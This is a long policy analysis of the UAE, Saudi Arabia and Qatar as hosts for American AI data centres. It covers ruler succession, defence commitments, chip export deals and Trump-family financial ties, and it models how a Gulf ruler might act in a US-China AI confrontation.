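The Emirati succession of May 2022 changed the least. Mohamed bin Zayed became president the day after his half-brother Khalifa died, but he had led the country in practice since Khalifa's stroke in 2014. In March 2023 he named his son, rather than one of his brothers, crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and made his brother Tahnoon a deputy ruler.

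Across these cases, new rulers mostly kept foreign contracts that brought in money or weapons, even when they changed foreign policy. The cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and none coincided with a confrontation between the United States, the Gulf's main protector, and China, its main customer. Sitting rulers also made some of the biggest breaks with past policy. King Faisal had reigned for nine years when he cut off oil to the United States, and the UAE left OPEC under the same president who had kept it in.

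### What research finds about leader change

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that a change of leader could shift economic growth substantially in autocracies, most of all where the leader faced few constraints, but they found no such effect in democracies. They studied 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy. Leaders usually lose power for reasons that also affect policy, such as a recession or a lost war, which makes it hard to tell what difference the new leader makes. The study measured growth rather than whether governments keep their promises, but it is good evidence that individuals matter more where institutions constrain them less.

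In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (2004), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith found that trade between pairs of countries fell after a change of leader where leaders depended on a small group of supporters. Democracies' trade was largely unaffected. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied alliances from 1919 to 1989. They found that non-democracies' alliances were more likely to end through a broken commitment when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the old one. They did not find this pattern in democracies.

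A Gulf succession from father to son usually leaves the same family in charge, so the alliance study gives less reason to expect a broken alliance than it would after a revolution. The 2017 change in the Saudi line of succession is less reassuring because it pushed aside other branches of the family. These studies also include many military dictatorships and one-party states, which may behave differently from Gulf monarchies.

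Clear succession rules seem to make monarchs more secure. *Delivering Stability* (2014), by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It found that monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. The paper's explanation is that the elite had less reason to rebel when it knew who would rule next, and that a young heir could wait his turn. None of the three Gulf states has such an automatic rule, though Abu Dhabi has had a clear heir since 2023.

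Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999), a comparison of Middle Eastern monarchies, argues that the Gulf dynasties survived partly because their ruling families share out the main ministries, so relatives have a lot to lose if a quarrel destroys the dynasty. Mohammed bin Salman has since concentrated power in his own line, which may make decisions quicker but leaves fewer senior princes with a stake in the dynasty's survival.

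### World Liberty Financial

The American side of the bargain has also become personal. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Trump had founded the cryptocurrency company four months earlier with his sons and the sons of Steve Witkoff, now his Middle East envoy. In his financial disclosure for 2025, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to Hindustan Times.

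The White House has denied any conflict of interest. World Liberty says that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff took part in the transaction and that claims linking it to chip policy are "100% false". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or the company's executives.

Washington approved large chip sales to G42 ten months after the purchase, which looks bad, but Washington had other reasons to favour the UAE, including the promised investment in the US and, later, Emirati help in the war. Humain also received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 without any known Saudi stake in World Liberty. This makes it less likely that the purchase was a condition of the approvals, though Saudi Arabia had its own financial ties to Trump's family. In 2021 its sovereign wealth fund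 put $2 billion into Affinity Partners, the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner.

Such ties may not secure much loyalty. Saudi money did not stop Trump from starting a war with Iran that Riyadh opposed. A well-connected Saudi told The Economist that Trump doesn't stay loyal to anyone for long, according to Minval Politika's Russian version of the article.

### What the midterm elections changed

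Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will be able to investigate these deals from January, according to The Straits Times' *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House oversight committee, has said it will look into the family's cryptocurrency business, according to Meyer's *Democrats are preparing to probe the Trump family's finances*. Senator Elizabeth Warren is seeking the chair of the Senate banking committee, and Democrats also plan to investigate MGX's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Fraza's *Демократи готують розслідування криптобізнесу Трампа та його родини* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

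*Middle East Monarchies Brace for Trump Corruption Probe* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the Gulf governments are preparing for the inquiries "with dread". According to Adevărul's *Monarhiile din Golf se tem de anchetele democraților americani*, Democrats have warned all three governments that refusing to cooperate could damage relations, but diplomats do not expect the governments to hand over private correspondence. The governments say their dealings were legal and transparent. Investigators will probably learn more from American companies and banks, which are easier to subpoena than a foreign national security adviser.

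Congress cannot withdraw a chip licence through an investigation. It could pass a bill against the exports, but Trump could veto it. Early counts gave the Democrats at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats, far below the 290 and 67 needed to override a veto (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM before the vote that he did not expect a complete reversal even if Democrats won the House, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend so much on each other.

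The inquiries could still make officials more cautious. The Commerce Department must decide by 6 April 2027 whether G42 keeps its exemption from chip licences. That is three months after the new Congress takes office, and any extension would attract close attention. The greater risk for Abu Dhabi comes in January 2029, when Trump must leave office. His successor might withdraw the UAE's better terms because they look like a favour to the Trump family, even if G42 has kept every promise.

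### When personal rule makes promises firmer

Concentrated power also has advantages for a foreign partner. G42 announced its break with its Chinese partners within ten months of Tahnoon accepting Washington's demands, while a democracy might have spent that long debating whether to comply. A Gulf ruler who wants a data centre can also provide land, power and a large customer at once, with little worry that an opposition party will win the next election and cancel the project.

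Over the past decade, leaders have also stayed in power longer in the Gulf than in Washington. Tamim has ruled Qatar since 2013, Mohamed bin Zayed has led the UAE in practice since 2014, and Mohammed bin Salman has been crown prince since 2017. In that time the American presidency has changed parties three times. The Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's chip rule after four months. The US-UAE agreement on AI lacks the protection of a treaty or an act of Congress, so American democracy does less to secure it than the research on alliances might suggest.

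A ruler's long tenure makes his promises more reliable only while he still wants to keep them. Tahnoon has strong reasons to protect G42's agreements in ordinary times, but in a confrontation with China he could decide within a day that the UAE's safety or trade mattered more, and only the president could stop him.

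## The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar compared as hosts

A few men hold power in each of the three states, and all three rely for their defence and chip supplies on decisions that an American president can reverse. Otherwise they are very different hosts. The UAE has the widest legal access to American chips, but it also took the heaviest Iranian fire. Saudi Arabia has much more room to spread out its data centres, and more Chinese cloud companies. In November 2026 Qatar won permission to buy 300,000 chips, but it has hardly begun to build. Which state looks most reliable depends on what the owner of the chips most fears losing.

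### What the defence commitments are worth in law

None of the three has a mutual-defence treaty approved by the US Senate. Qatar has the most strongly worded American security commitment. On 29 September 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha, Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025). It commits the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security, and to respond with military force if necessary. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* says no Arab country had previously received so explicit a guarantee. A large data centre might count as critical infrastructure, though the order does not define the term. Because the order refers to armed attacks, it would not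 cover a Chinese threat to stop buying Qatari gas.

The order leaves the president to decide which measures are appropriate. It gives Qatar no right enforceable in court, and Congress must still fund any spending. Any president can revoke it with another order. The Associated Press (2025) reported that it was unclear what weight the pledge would carry. Iran attacked Qatar five months after Trump signed the order, so the pledge did not deter Tehran. But American forces were already at war with Iran, so the attack does not show whether Washington would enter a new war to defend Qatar.

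Qatar has also been a Major Non-NATO Ally since March 2022. Trump announced the same status for Saudi Arabia in November 2025 and formally granted it on 13 January 2026, in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026). The status brings military and economic privileges but no promise of defence, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the president must notify Congress 30 days before granting or ending the status, but Congress does not vote. Joe Biden ended Afghanistan's designation this way in September 2022, a year after the Taliban took power.

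Saudi Arabia also signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it expands American military access to the kingdom and commits Riyadh to pay part of the American costs. Saudi Arabia had wanted a ratified treaty like NATO's, according to Daily Sabah. Presidents have usually been able to end agreements that the Senate never approved, though the text of this one may require notice.

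Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India shares. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments signed a letter of intent to develop the partnership, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Such letters are not normally binding. An older defence agreement, signed in 1994 and updated in 2019, covers joint exercises, stored American equipment and weapons transfers, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington. The published descriptions of these arrangements contain no pledge to defend the UAE. The UAE, which bombed Iran alongside the United States, therefore has a weaker written assurance than Qatar, which acted as a mediator.

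A president could probably undo all of these commitments alone, and could undo the Qatari order and the Emirati title most quickly. American bases, radars and trained crews would take longer to withdraw, and they protect a data centre better than a title does.

### Qatar's chip deal and gas contracts

The chairman of Qai, Qatar's state AI company, also heads the prime minister's executive office, according to Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*. Qai's joint venture with Brookfield is meant to build a large computing centre in Qatar, as well as projects abroad. Brookfield (2025) did not give the centre's capacity in its announcement. Brookfield's asset-management arm has its headquarters in New York, so American law applies to Qai's main partner as well as to Qai's chips.

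Little of this is running yet. In October 2026 Qai was installing AI chips with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The telecoms company Ooredoo had 40 MW of data-centre capacity in June 2024, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia to launch in the Middle East despite US export ban*, but the figure is not for Qatar alone. Ooredoo has since joined Nvidia and Nokia in an AI computing platform aimed at Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). Washington has influence over that business too. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, chips going to Indonesia, where Ooredoo has a large affiliate, need an American licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the US, as Katten explains.

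On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Qai may buy 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. The deal sets conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the department is to monitor compliance.

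The number of chips gives a rough idea of the power they would need. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, puts a gigawatt of computing at about 500,000 chips:

300,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.6 GW

At the ratio in Humain's October order, that would be about 0.7 GW. If Qatar paid Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, Qai's third would cost $6 billion or $7 billion, which the $20 billion Brookfield venture could afford. The other two-thirds depend on American companies that the department did not name. The Qatari account of the AI partnership signed that day did not include locations, funding or a timetable, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*.

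Qatar's allowance of up to 300,000 chips is far larger than the 35,000 Washington approved for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025, as the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) points out, but the comparison overstates Qatar's lead. *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that Washington had already planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, with the Emiratis investing a dollar in the US for every dollar of chips. Listed companies in the UAE have not needed a licence since July 2026, while Qatar's allowance is capped.

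Qatar's most lasting tie to China is gas. In November 2022 the state company QatarEnergy agreed to sell Sinopec, a Chinese state company, 4 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year for 27 years. China National Petroleum Corporation signed a contract of the same size and length in June 2023, and Sinopec agreed to buy another 3 million tonnes a year that November. The three contracts total 11 million tonnes a year, a seventh of Qatar's pre-war export capacity of about 77 million. Both Chinese companies also bought small stakes in the expansion of the gas field.

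Qatar's gas contracts with China run into the 2050s, long after any chip installed in 2027 will be obsolete, so Qatar has good reason to avoid a lasting quarrel with Beijing. China would also find the gas hard to give up, because Qatar supplied roughly a quarter of China's liquefied natural gas imports in 2024, and buyers under such contracts usually have to pay for a minimum amount even if they refuse delivery. Qatar could sell refused cargoes to Japan, South Korea or Europe, though probably at a lower price. A sudden Chinese boycott is therefore less likely than steady diplomatic pressure.

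### The three hosts side by side

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip access in law | No licence for ministries and listed companies; G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 | Licence needed; Humain approved for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in 2025 | Licence needed; up to 300,000 chips agreed through 2028 |
| Running and planned capacity | Small AI clusters running; Stargate UAE's first 200 MW being fitted out; 5 GW campus planned | 467 MW of data centres of all kinds; Humain plans 84 MW of Nvidia systems and targets 6 GW by 2034 | No reliable national figure; the chip deal would need about 0.6 to 0.7 GW |
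| American defence commitment | Major Defense Partner; no published pledge of defence | Strategic Defense Agreement; Major Non-NATO Ally | Executive order promising a response to attack; Major Non-NATO Ally |
| Chinese technology | Huawei equipment removed from G42, by its own account; extent in phone networks unclear | Huawei and Tencent clouds expanding; ByteDance arriving | Too little public evidence to judge |
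| Conduct in the 2026 war | Reportedly bombed Iran; later cut trade with it | Reportedly struck Iran in secret; kept more of its ties | Mediated; no known strikes on Iran |
| Exposure to attack | Nearly 3,000 Iranian missiles and drones; two Amazon sites hit | Attacks by Iran, the Houthis and militias in Iraq | Attacked by Iran; hosts Al Udeid |
| Who decides | Sheikh Tahnoon, under the president | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | The emir, through the prime minister's office and the sovereign wealth fund |

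**The UAE.** Washington can see more of what happens to its chips in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department keeps an export-control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling networks. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia's Humain has a similar arrangement. The UAE is also furthest along with construction. Its record on China is less reassuring, and its state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. The UAE's greatest weakness is physical, because the first gigawatt of its campus is likely to stay on one site near Al Dhafra.

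**Saudi Arabia.** Size is the kingdom's main advantage. Riyadh is about 600 km from the Iranian coast, more than twice as far as Abu Dhabi or Doha, and Neom is more than 1,000 km from Iran. Builders could spread sites far more widely than in the other two states. Distance also gives defenders more time to react, but the Houthis to the south have shown they can reach Riyadh. The kingdom looks weaker on the other questions. In 1973 and 2003 it restricted what American operations on its soil could do for the US military. Humain also depends on licences that Park says "may be ephemeral", and on money from a government whose economy is shrinking.

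**Qatar.** The best evidence for Qatar's reliability is its conduct during the blockade that began in 2017, when it kept Al Udeid air base open and went on sending gas through the Dolphin pipeline to the UAE, one of the countries blockading it. Cutting off the gas would have hurt the UAE's power stations, so this was a serious test of whether Qatar keeps its contracts. It would presumably honour its contracts with China just as carefully. However, Qatar is only about 160 km long, so spreading data centres out would protect them less than it would in Saudi Arabia. The rules in the new chip deal are also untested on any large cluster.

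### How the ranking changes

Saudi Arabia probably ranks first for physical survival. It is unclear from the evidence whether the UAE or Qatar ranks second. Iran fired more at the UAE than at Qatar, but the UAE had more targets and joined the fighting, and a different enemy might choose differently. An owner could also change the ranking by building underground in Abu Dhabi or putting everything on one site in Riyadh.

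A company more worried that the host will order it to stop might prefer the UAE or Qatar. The UAE's own ministries are to rely on Stargate UAE, and Qatar has the better record of keeping foreign operations going under pressure. Neither advantage is decisive. The UAE could cut off foreign users while keeping its ministries connected, and Qatar's record comes from a garrisoned military base and a pipeline, not data centers. Saudi Arabia ranks third because of its record of restrictions, but earlier kings imposed them, so the gap may be smaller than that record suggests.

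Washington would probably rank the UAE first at keeping computing power from China. American inspectors have more access there, Washington has more leverage, and G42 has more to lose. Saudi Arabia ranks lower because Humain works in a market where Chinese cloud companies are growing. Qatar cannot be ranked with confidence. American companies are to run two-thirds of its permitted chips, which should help, but the comparable share in the Emirati plan of 2025 was presumably four-fifths. Qatar has also had few chips to leak, so the lack of a scandal there means little.

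The UAE also offers the most room to grow, at least for the American companies whose exemptions have no end date. Which country comes second depends on whether permission or construction matters more. Qatar has the larger allowance, while Saudi Arabia has more data centres running and a published delivery schedule for Humain's first chips. If American companies install even half of their 200,000 chips in Qatar by the end of 2028, they will be running at least 200 MW there, as much as Stargate UAE's first stage. That would make Qatar's conduct as a host much easier to judge.

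## How a host might act in a US-China confrontation over AI

Suppose Washington and Beijing both come to believe that a lead of a few months in AI could decide which of them dominates the other. American companies are training new models in Gulf data centres and doing some work there for the US military. China demands that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar stop both. The two powers are not yet fighting, China is still buying Gulf oil and gas, and each ruler has a few days or weeks to answer.

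Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in *Situational Awareness* (2024) how governments might come to believe this. He expected a takeoff that would soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that even a few months' lead at that stage could bring a decisive military advantage. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the country that was behind would have "an enormous incentive for first strike" against its rival's data centres. The scenario only requires both governments to believe these claims, whether or not he is right.

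Iran already made a similar demand in October 2026, when the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region not to give "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that helped attack his country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Work on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects had generally continued through the war and Iran's earlier threats. But the UAE had already cut off its trade with Iran by then, so it had little business left to lose, and China could threaten much more of its business.

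### Five possible responses

| Response | Who could order it | How fast it works | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation with Washington | The ruler or his senior AI official | At once for work already running; days to remove Chinese customers | China, when the host refuses its demand |
| Cooperation with limits on use | The ruler or a security official, through the operator | Days; longer if the work has to move | The operator at once; China only if someone tells it |
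| Delay of power or construction | A minister, a utility or a permit office | Weeks or months | Perhaps nobody, because it looks like an ordinary delay |
| Covert access for China | The ruler or a company executive; staff could also act alone | Hours to weeks | Nobody at first |
| Halt or seizure | The ruler, through the police or the power company | Minutes or hours to stop work; weeks or more to use seized machines | Everyone with work running there |

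A host that **cooperated fully** would refuse China's demand, let all American work continue, remove Chinese customers and share its records with Washington. The UAE has already promised some of this. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative, in January 2026, and in November it and eight other American partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National. China could respond by buying less oil, withholding parts and investment, or launching cyberattacks on the data centres. Washington could offer more chips, dollars and missile interceptors.

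Washington would find it harder to deter an attack on a data centre in the Gulf than on one at home. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner suggested that the US might have to protect its AI data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. Beijing would probably find that threat less believable for one in Abu Dhabi than for one in Texas.

**Limits on use.** A host could keep the data centres open but forbid military work, large training runs, or both. Saudi Arabia made similar distinctions when it cut off fuel to the US military in 1973 and restricted American aircraft in 2003. A ban on military work would do little harm if the operator could move that work to the US. A ban on large training runs would be more serious because they are harder to move.

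China would have trouble checking whether the host had kept its word. Electricity records would not be enough, since a cluster answering users' questions can draw about as much power as one training a model. Beijing might ask to send inspectors, but an American operator would surely refuse to admit them. Washington could accept the limits quietly, or hold up the next shipment of chips until the host lifted them.

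The UAE could slow the campus without switching off any chips by holding up either of two power projects that state-backed companies are building. The National describes a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra, meant specifically for data centres, and a solar and battery project due to supply another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. Builders already face delays because of equipment shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, EnterpriseAM reports, so an owner might not learn for months that the cause was political.

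Washington would struggle to punish a delay it could not prove was deliberate, but it could send the chips to another country. The delay might not satisfy China either, because American companies could keep training models on the machines they already had.

**Covert access.** The host could publicly side with Washington while letting a Chinese company rent American chips through an intermediary, or letting someone on site copy a model's weights. If Washington found out, it could cut off the operator's future supplies under its remote-access rule. A ruler might give China access as insurance, and China could reward him for it, but it could also blackmail him later by threatening to reveal the arrangement.

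A host government can stop a data centre by ordering the staff to leave or by cutting the power, though backup generators may keep it running for a while. Seizing the machines and using them is much harder, because the American operator could lock the host out and delete the models on them from abroad. The host would gain much more if it also captured a highly capable model.

Washington could withdraw chip licences, which would stop new shipments and spare parts but not machines already running. It could also freeze the host's American investments and withhold missile interceptors. China could offer Huawei systems and buy more oil. But China did little to protect its Gulf partners from Iran, so a host that seized American data centres would give up its main protector without gaining another.

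### When loyalty pays

A ruler choosing between loyalty to Washington and neutrality has to compare rewards that may come later with costs that begin at once. Let *p* be his estimate of the probability that the US prevails. *G* is what he gains from having been loyal rather than neutral if it does. *L* is what he loses from having been loyal rather than neutral if China prevails. *E* is the immediate cost of exposure, such as lost oil sales or an attack on a data centre, which he bears whoever wins. Loyalty pays when:

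*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *E*

Rearranging this gives the lowest confidence in an American victory at which loyalty pays:

*p* > (*L* + *E*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose *G* and *L* are each worth 100 points, *E* is worth 20, and the ruler thinks the US has a 70 per cent chance of prevailing. His expected gain from loyalty is 70 points and his expected cost is 50 (30 + 20), for a net gain of 20. The table shows how his decision depends on the other terms.

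| Invented case | *G* | *L* | *E* | Confidence in the US needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Washington treats neutral states almost as well as loyal ones | 40 | 100 | 20 | 86% |
| China retaliates harder at once | 100 | 100 | 60 | 80% |
| The winner can reward or punish ten times as much | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 51% |

The last row is closest to a contest that both powers think will be decisive. Immediate losses hardly matter in that case, and the ruler should back whichever side he thinks is more likely to win. That favours Washington as long as he expects it to win, but he could switch sides quickly if a Chinese breakthrough changed his mind.

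The inequality compares only loyalty and neutrality, though, and a ruler could also choose limits on use. Suppose limits earn him 80 points instead of 100 if the US prevails, cost him 50 instead of 100 if China does, and reduce his immediate costs from 20 to 5. At the same 70 per cent confidence, the expected results are:

Full cooperation: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 20

Limits on use: 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 36

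Neutrality: 0

With these numbers, he would choose limits whenever he put the chance of an American victory between about 42 and 93 per cent. Washington could change his choice by making clear that partial cooperation would earn a much smaller reward. If limits earned him only 50 points, their expected value would fall to 15, and he would do better to cooperate fully.

### How past cases bear on the terms

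**Confidence in the US (*p*).** American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, which should make Gulf rulers fairly confident in the US. Emirati funds also own shares in leading American AI companies, so Abu Dhabi may know more about the race than most governments do. But G42's chief executive was warning American officials about DeepSeek in 2024, before its success shocked the industry. Rulers who remember that may not treat America's larger supply of chips as decisive.

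**The reward for loyalty (*G*).** The UAE won better chip terms in July 2026, partly for its help against Iran, which suggests that Washington rewards loyalty. But Qatar, which had acted as a mediator, won permission for 300,000 chips four months later, and Washington did not punish Saudi Arabia for cutting oil production with Russia in 2022. A ruler could reasonably conclude that Washington rewards its friends but soon forgives those who stay neutral, which would make *G* fairly small.

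**The loss if China wins (*L*).** This is the hardest term to judge because none of the cases ended with China defeating the US. Beijing is not known to have punished the UAE when G42 dropped Huawei, but that was a small loss for China. It might remember a host's help to the US in a decisive contest for much longer. Qatar has particular reason to worry because it has contracts to sell gas to China into the 2050s.

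**The immediate cost (*E*).** Iran's attacks are the clearest evidence that American facilities can be dangerous to their hosts. The UAE was slow to cut off trade with Iran, which suggests that the prospect of losing business with China would weigh heavily too. But China would hurt itself by refusing Gulf oil and gas, so it might begin with smaller threats.

These terms measure what matters to the ruler, who may care more about keeping his throne than about national income. If he thought either power might help a rival relative replace him, that fear could outweigh any gain or loss in trade.

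### How much time an owner would lose

An American company that lost its Gulf data centres would fall back to the computing power it had some time earlier. Suppose its computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and it loses a share *f*. It keeps 1 − *f* and needs *t* years of growth to get back to where it was:

(1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* = 1

*t* = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems and finds that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. A company's total stock of chips may grow at a different rate, so the table also shows the setback for a company whose computing power quadruples every year.

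| Share of computing power lost | Setback at *g* = 2.5 | Setback at *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 11 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 42 days | 28 days |
| 30% | 142 days | 94 days |
| 50% | 276 days | 183 days |

Faster growth shortens the setback in days, but more happens in each of those days.

There is no good public figure for the Gulf's current share of AI computing. In March 2025 the US had about 75 per cent of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and China 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for all other countries. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so 10 per cent is a rough upper limit on the Gulf's share.

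The 2.6 per cent in the first row is an estimate for 2030. S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add less than 2 per cent of world data-centre capacity by then. If American companies ran all of it, and the US had a legal claim over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity, as Richardson and colleagues' figures suggest, losing it would reduce the American total by about 2.6 per cent. That would set the American industry as a whole back by about a week and a half.

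A single company could fare much worse. A developer with 2 GW in total and 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would lose 10 per cent of its computing, or 42 days. If it had 600 MW there, it would lose 142 days. Against a rival three months behind, the smaller loss would use up almost half of the developer's lead, and the larger one would put it behind the rival. A temporary halt would matter less. If the host cut off the 200 MW for 60 days, the developer would lose only about six days' worth of its total computing.

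The formula assumes that the owner's remaining capacity keeps growing at the usual rate, but the owner might buy replacements faster or find none for sale. It also leaves out research ideas, which progress depends on as well as chips, and timing, since losing a cluster in the final week of a training run is worse than losing it between runs. Most importantly, it measures only lost computing power. If a thief copied the weights of the company's best model, *f* would stay at zero, but the theft might erase the company's entire lead over a rival.

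### The argument over building in the Gulf

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case against Gulf clusters in June 2024. He thought the clusters then being planned might train and run AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He warned that someone with physical access could steal the weights, and that the monarchies could seize the data centres "when the AGI race gets hot" or get their way by hinting that they might. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting AGI data centres abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

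The US is widely believed to store nuclear bombs in Turkey and several European countries. American troops guard them, and the bombs have locks that need codes from American authorities. Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore supports strict American control at least as much as it supports keeping everything at home. The Gulf data centres have civilian guards and no proven equivalent of the codes, so his worry is reasonable under present arrangements.

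Aramco's history supports his fear of implied threats more than his fear of sudden seizure. Saudi Arabia bought the company gradually, but the possibility of nationalisation was enough to make its owners lobby Washington on the king's behalf.

Model weights could also be stolen from data centres in the United States. Researchers who visited a G42 data centre for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards, but they questioned whether those standards were enough to protect data centres in either the UAE or the United States from state-backed attackers. Aschenbrenner also harshly criticised security at American AI companies. Moving a cluster to the United States would not make its weights safe, though American authorities could more easily vet the staff and guard the building.

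Aschenbrenner denied that the US needed Gulf electricity. He estimated that gas from about 1,200 new wells could power a 100 GW cluster, that 40 rigs could drill those wells in less than a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He blamed American permitting rules and climate commitments for the shortage. Two years later, new American data centres could still wait years for a grid connection. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where he expected a security response but commercial deals and looser export controls followed.

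Think tanks have also warned of the danger of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that companies choosing sites on ordinary commercial grounds will miss security risks tied to a site's location, owner, host country and the work done there. Marks reports in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Sam Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis had warned in The Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centres. The strikes on Amazon proved them right about the threat, although the attacker was Iran and the damaged sites were ordinary cloud data centres.

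Supporters of hosting reply that the US can manage these risks and needs the capacity. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argue that the deals strengthen American computing and raise no concern that the US cannot address. The official answer relies partly on American ownership. The 2025 framework requires American companies to own and operate at least 80 per cent of the chips, according to TubeGraph, a machine-made podcast summary and therefore a weak source. Such a rule would put most of the chips under American law, but the host would still control the land and the power supply.

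Combs reported that officials such as Jacob Helberg have also put faith in G42's tracking plan. Tracking would make covert access riskier for the host, but it would not prevent a power cut or a ban on military work.

Mohammed Soliman makes the broadest case for hosting. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, he describes the US and China as running a "compute marathon" in which the side with more total computing power will lead. He argues that the US must therefore build with partners abroad, mainly in the Gulf. He told EnterpriseAM that Gulf data centres could serve regions that those in America cannot reach.

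Soliman also expects the Gulf to gain "growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep". That would undercut the idea that dependence will keep the hosts loyal. If open models and other suppliers gave them alternatives, Washington would have less influence over them in a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, already calls this influence "fragile" unless the US backs it with resilient sites and enforceable rules.

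Much of the disagreement is about whether Gulf data centres add to American computing or replace some of it. For example, if a company that can run 100 units of computing at home adds 10 more in the Gulf, it is 38 days ahead of where it would have been (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 2.5 years), and losing the Gulf site only takes it back to 100. If it instead moves 10 of its 100 units to the Gulf, losing them leaves it with 90 and puts it 42 days behind.

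Soliman's case is strongest if electricity is the main limit on AI computing, because Gulf power lets companies run chips that would otherwise wait for a connection. If chips are the main limit, Gulf sites take them from American ones. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* makes this objection, saying that every major AI company is trying to buy every chip it can find. It adds that China cannot make the Gulf a significantly better offer, so Washington can demand strict terms. The National reports that electricity is increasingly the bottleneck, which favours Soliman, though this could change again.

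Soliman and Aschenbrenner also have different timescales in mind. Soliman is thinking of a contest lasting decades, in which the US could withstand losing a data centre for a year if hosting had given it more computing overall. Aschenbrenner is thinking of a takeoff lasting months, when the US might be unable to replace the lost computing in time. A company that takes both possibilities seriously can use Gulf capacity for ordinary work without relying on it for its most important training runs.

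### What owners can do beforehand

Keeping the most capable models out of the Gulf is the best way to protect their weights. This matters even while the Gulf's share of computing is tiny, because weights could be stolen from a single site. A company could serve Gulf, Asian and African customers with models it had already released, and train and store its newest ones in the US. Gulf customers would get the best models later, and Emirati officials, who hope to connect their whole government to the most advanced AI, would probably object.

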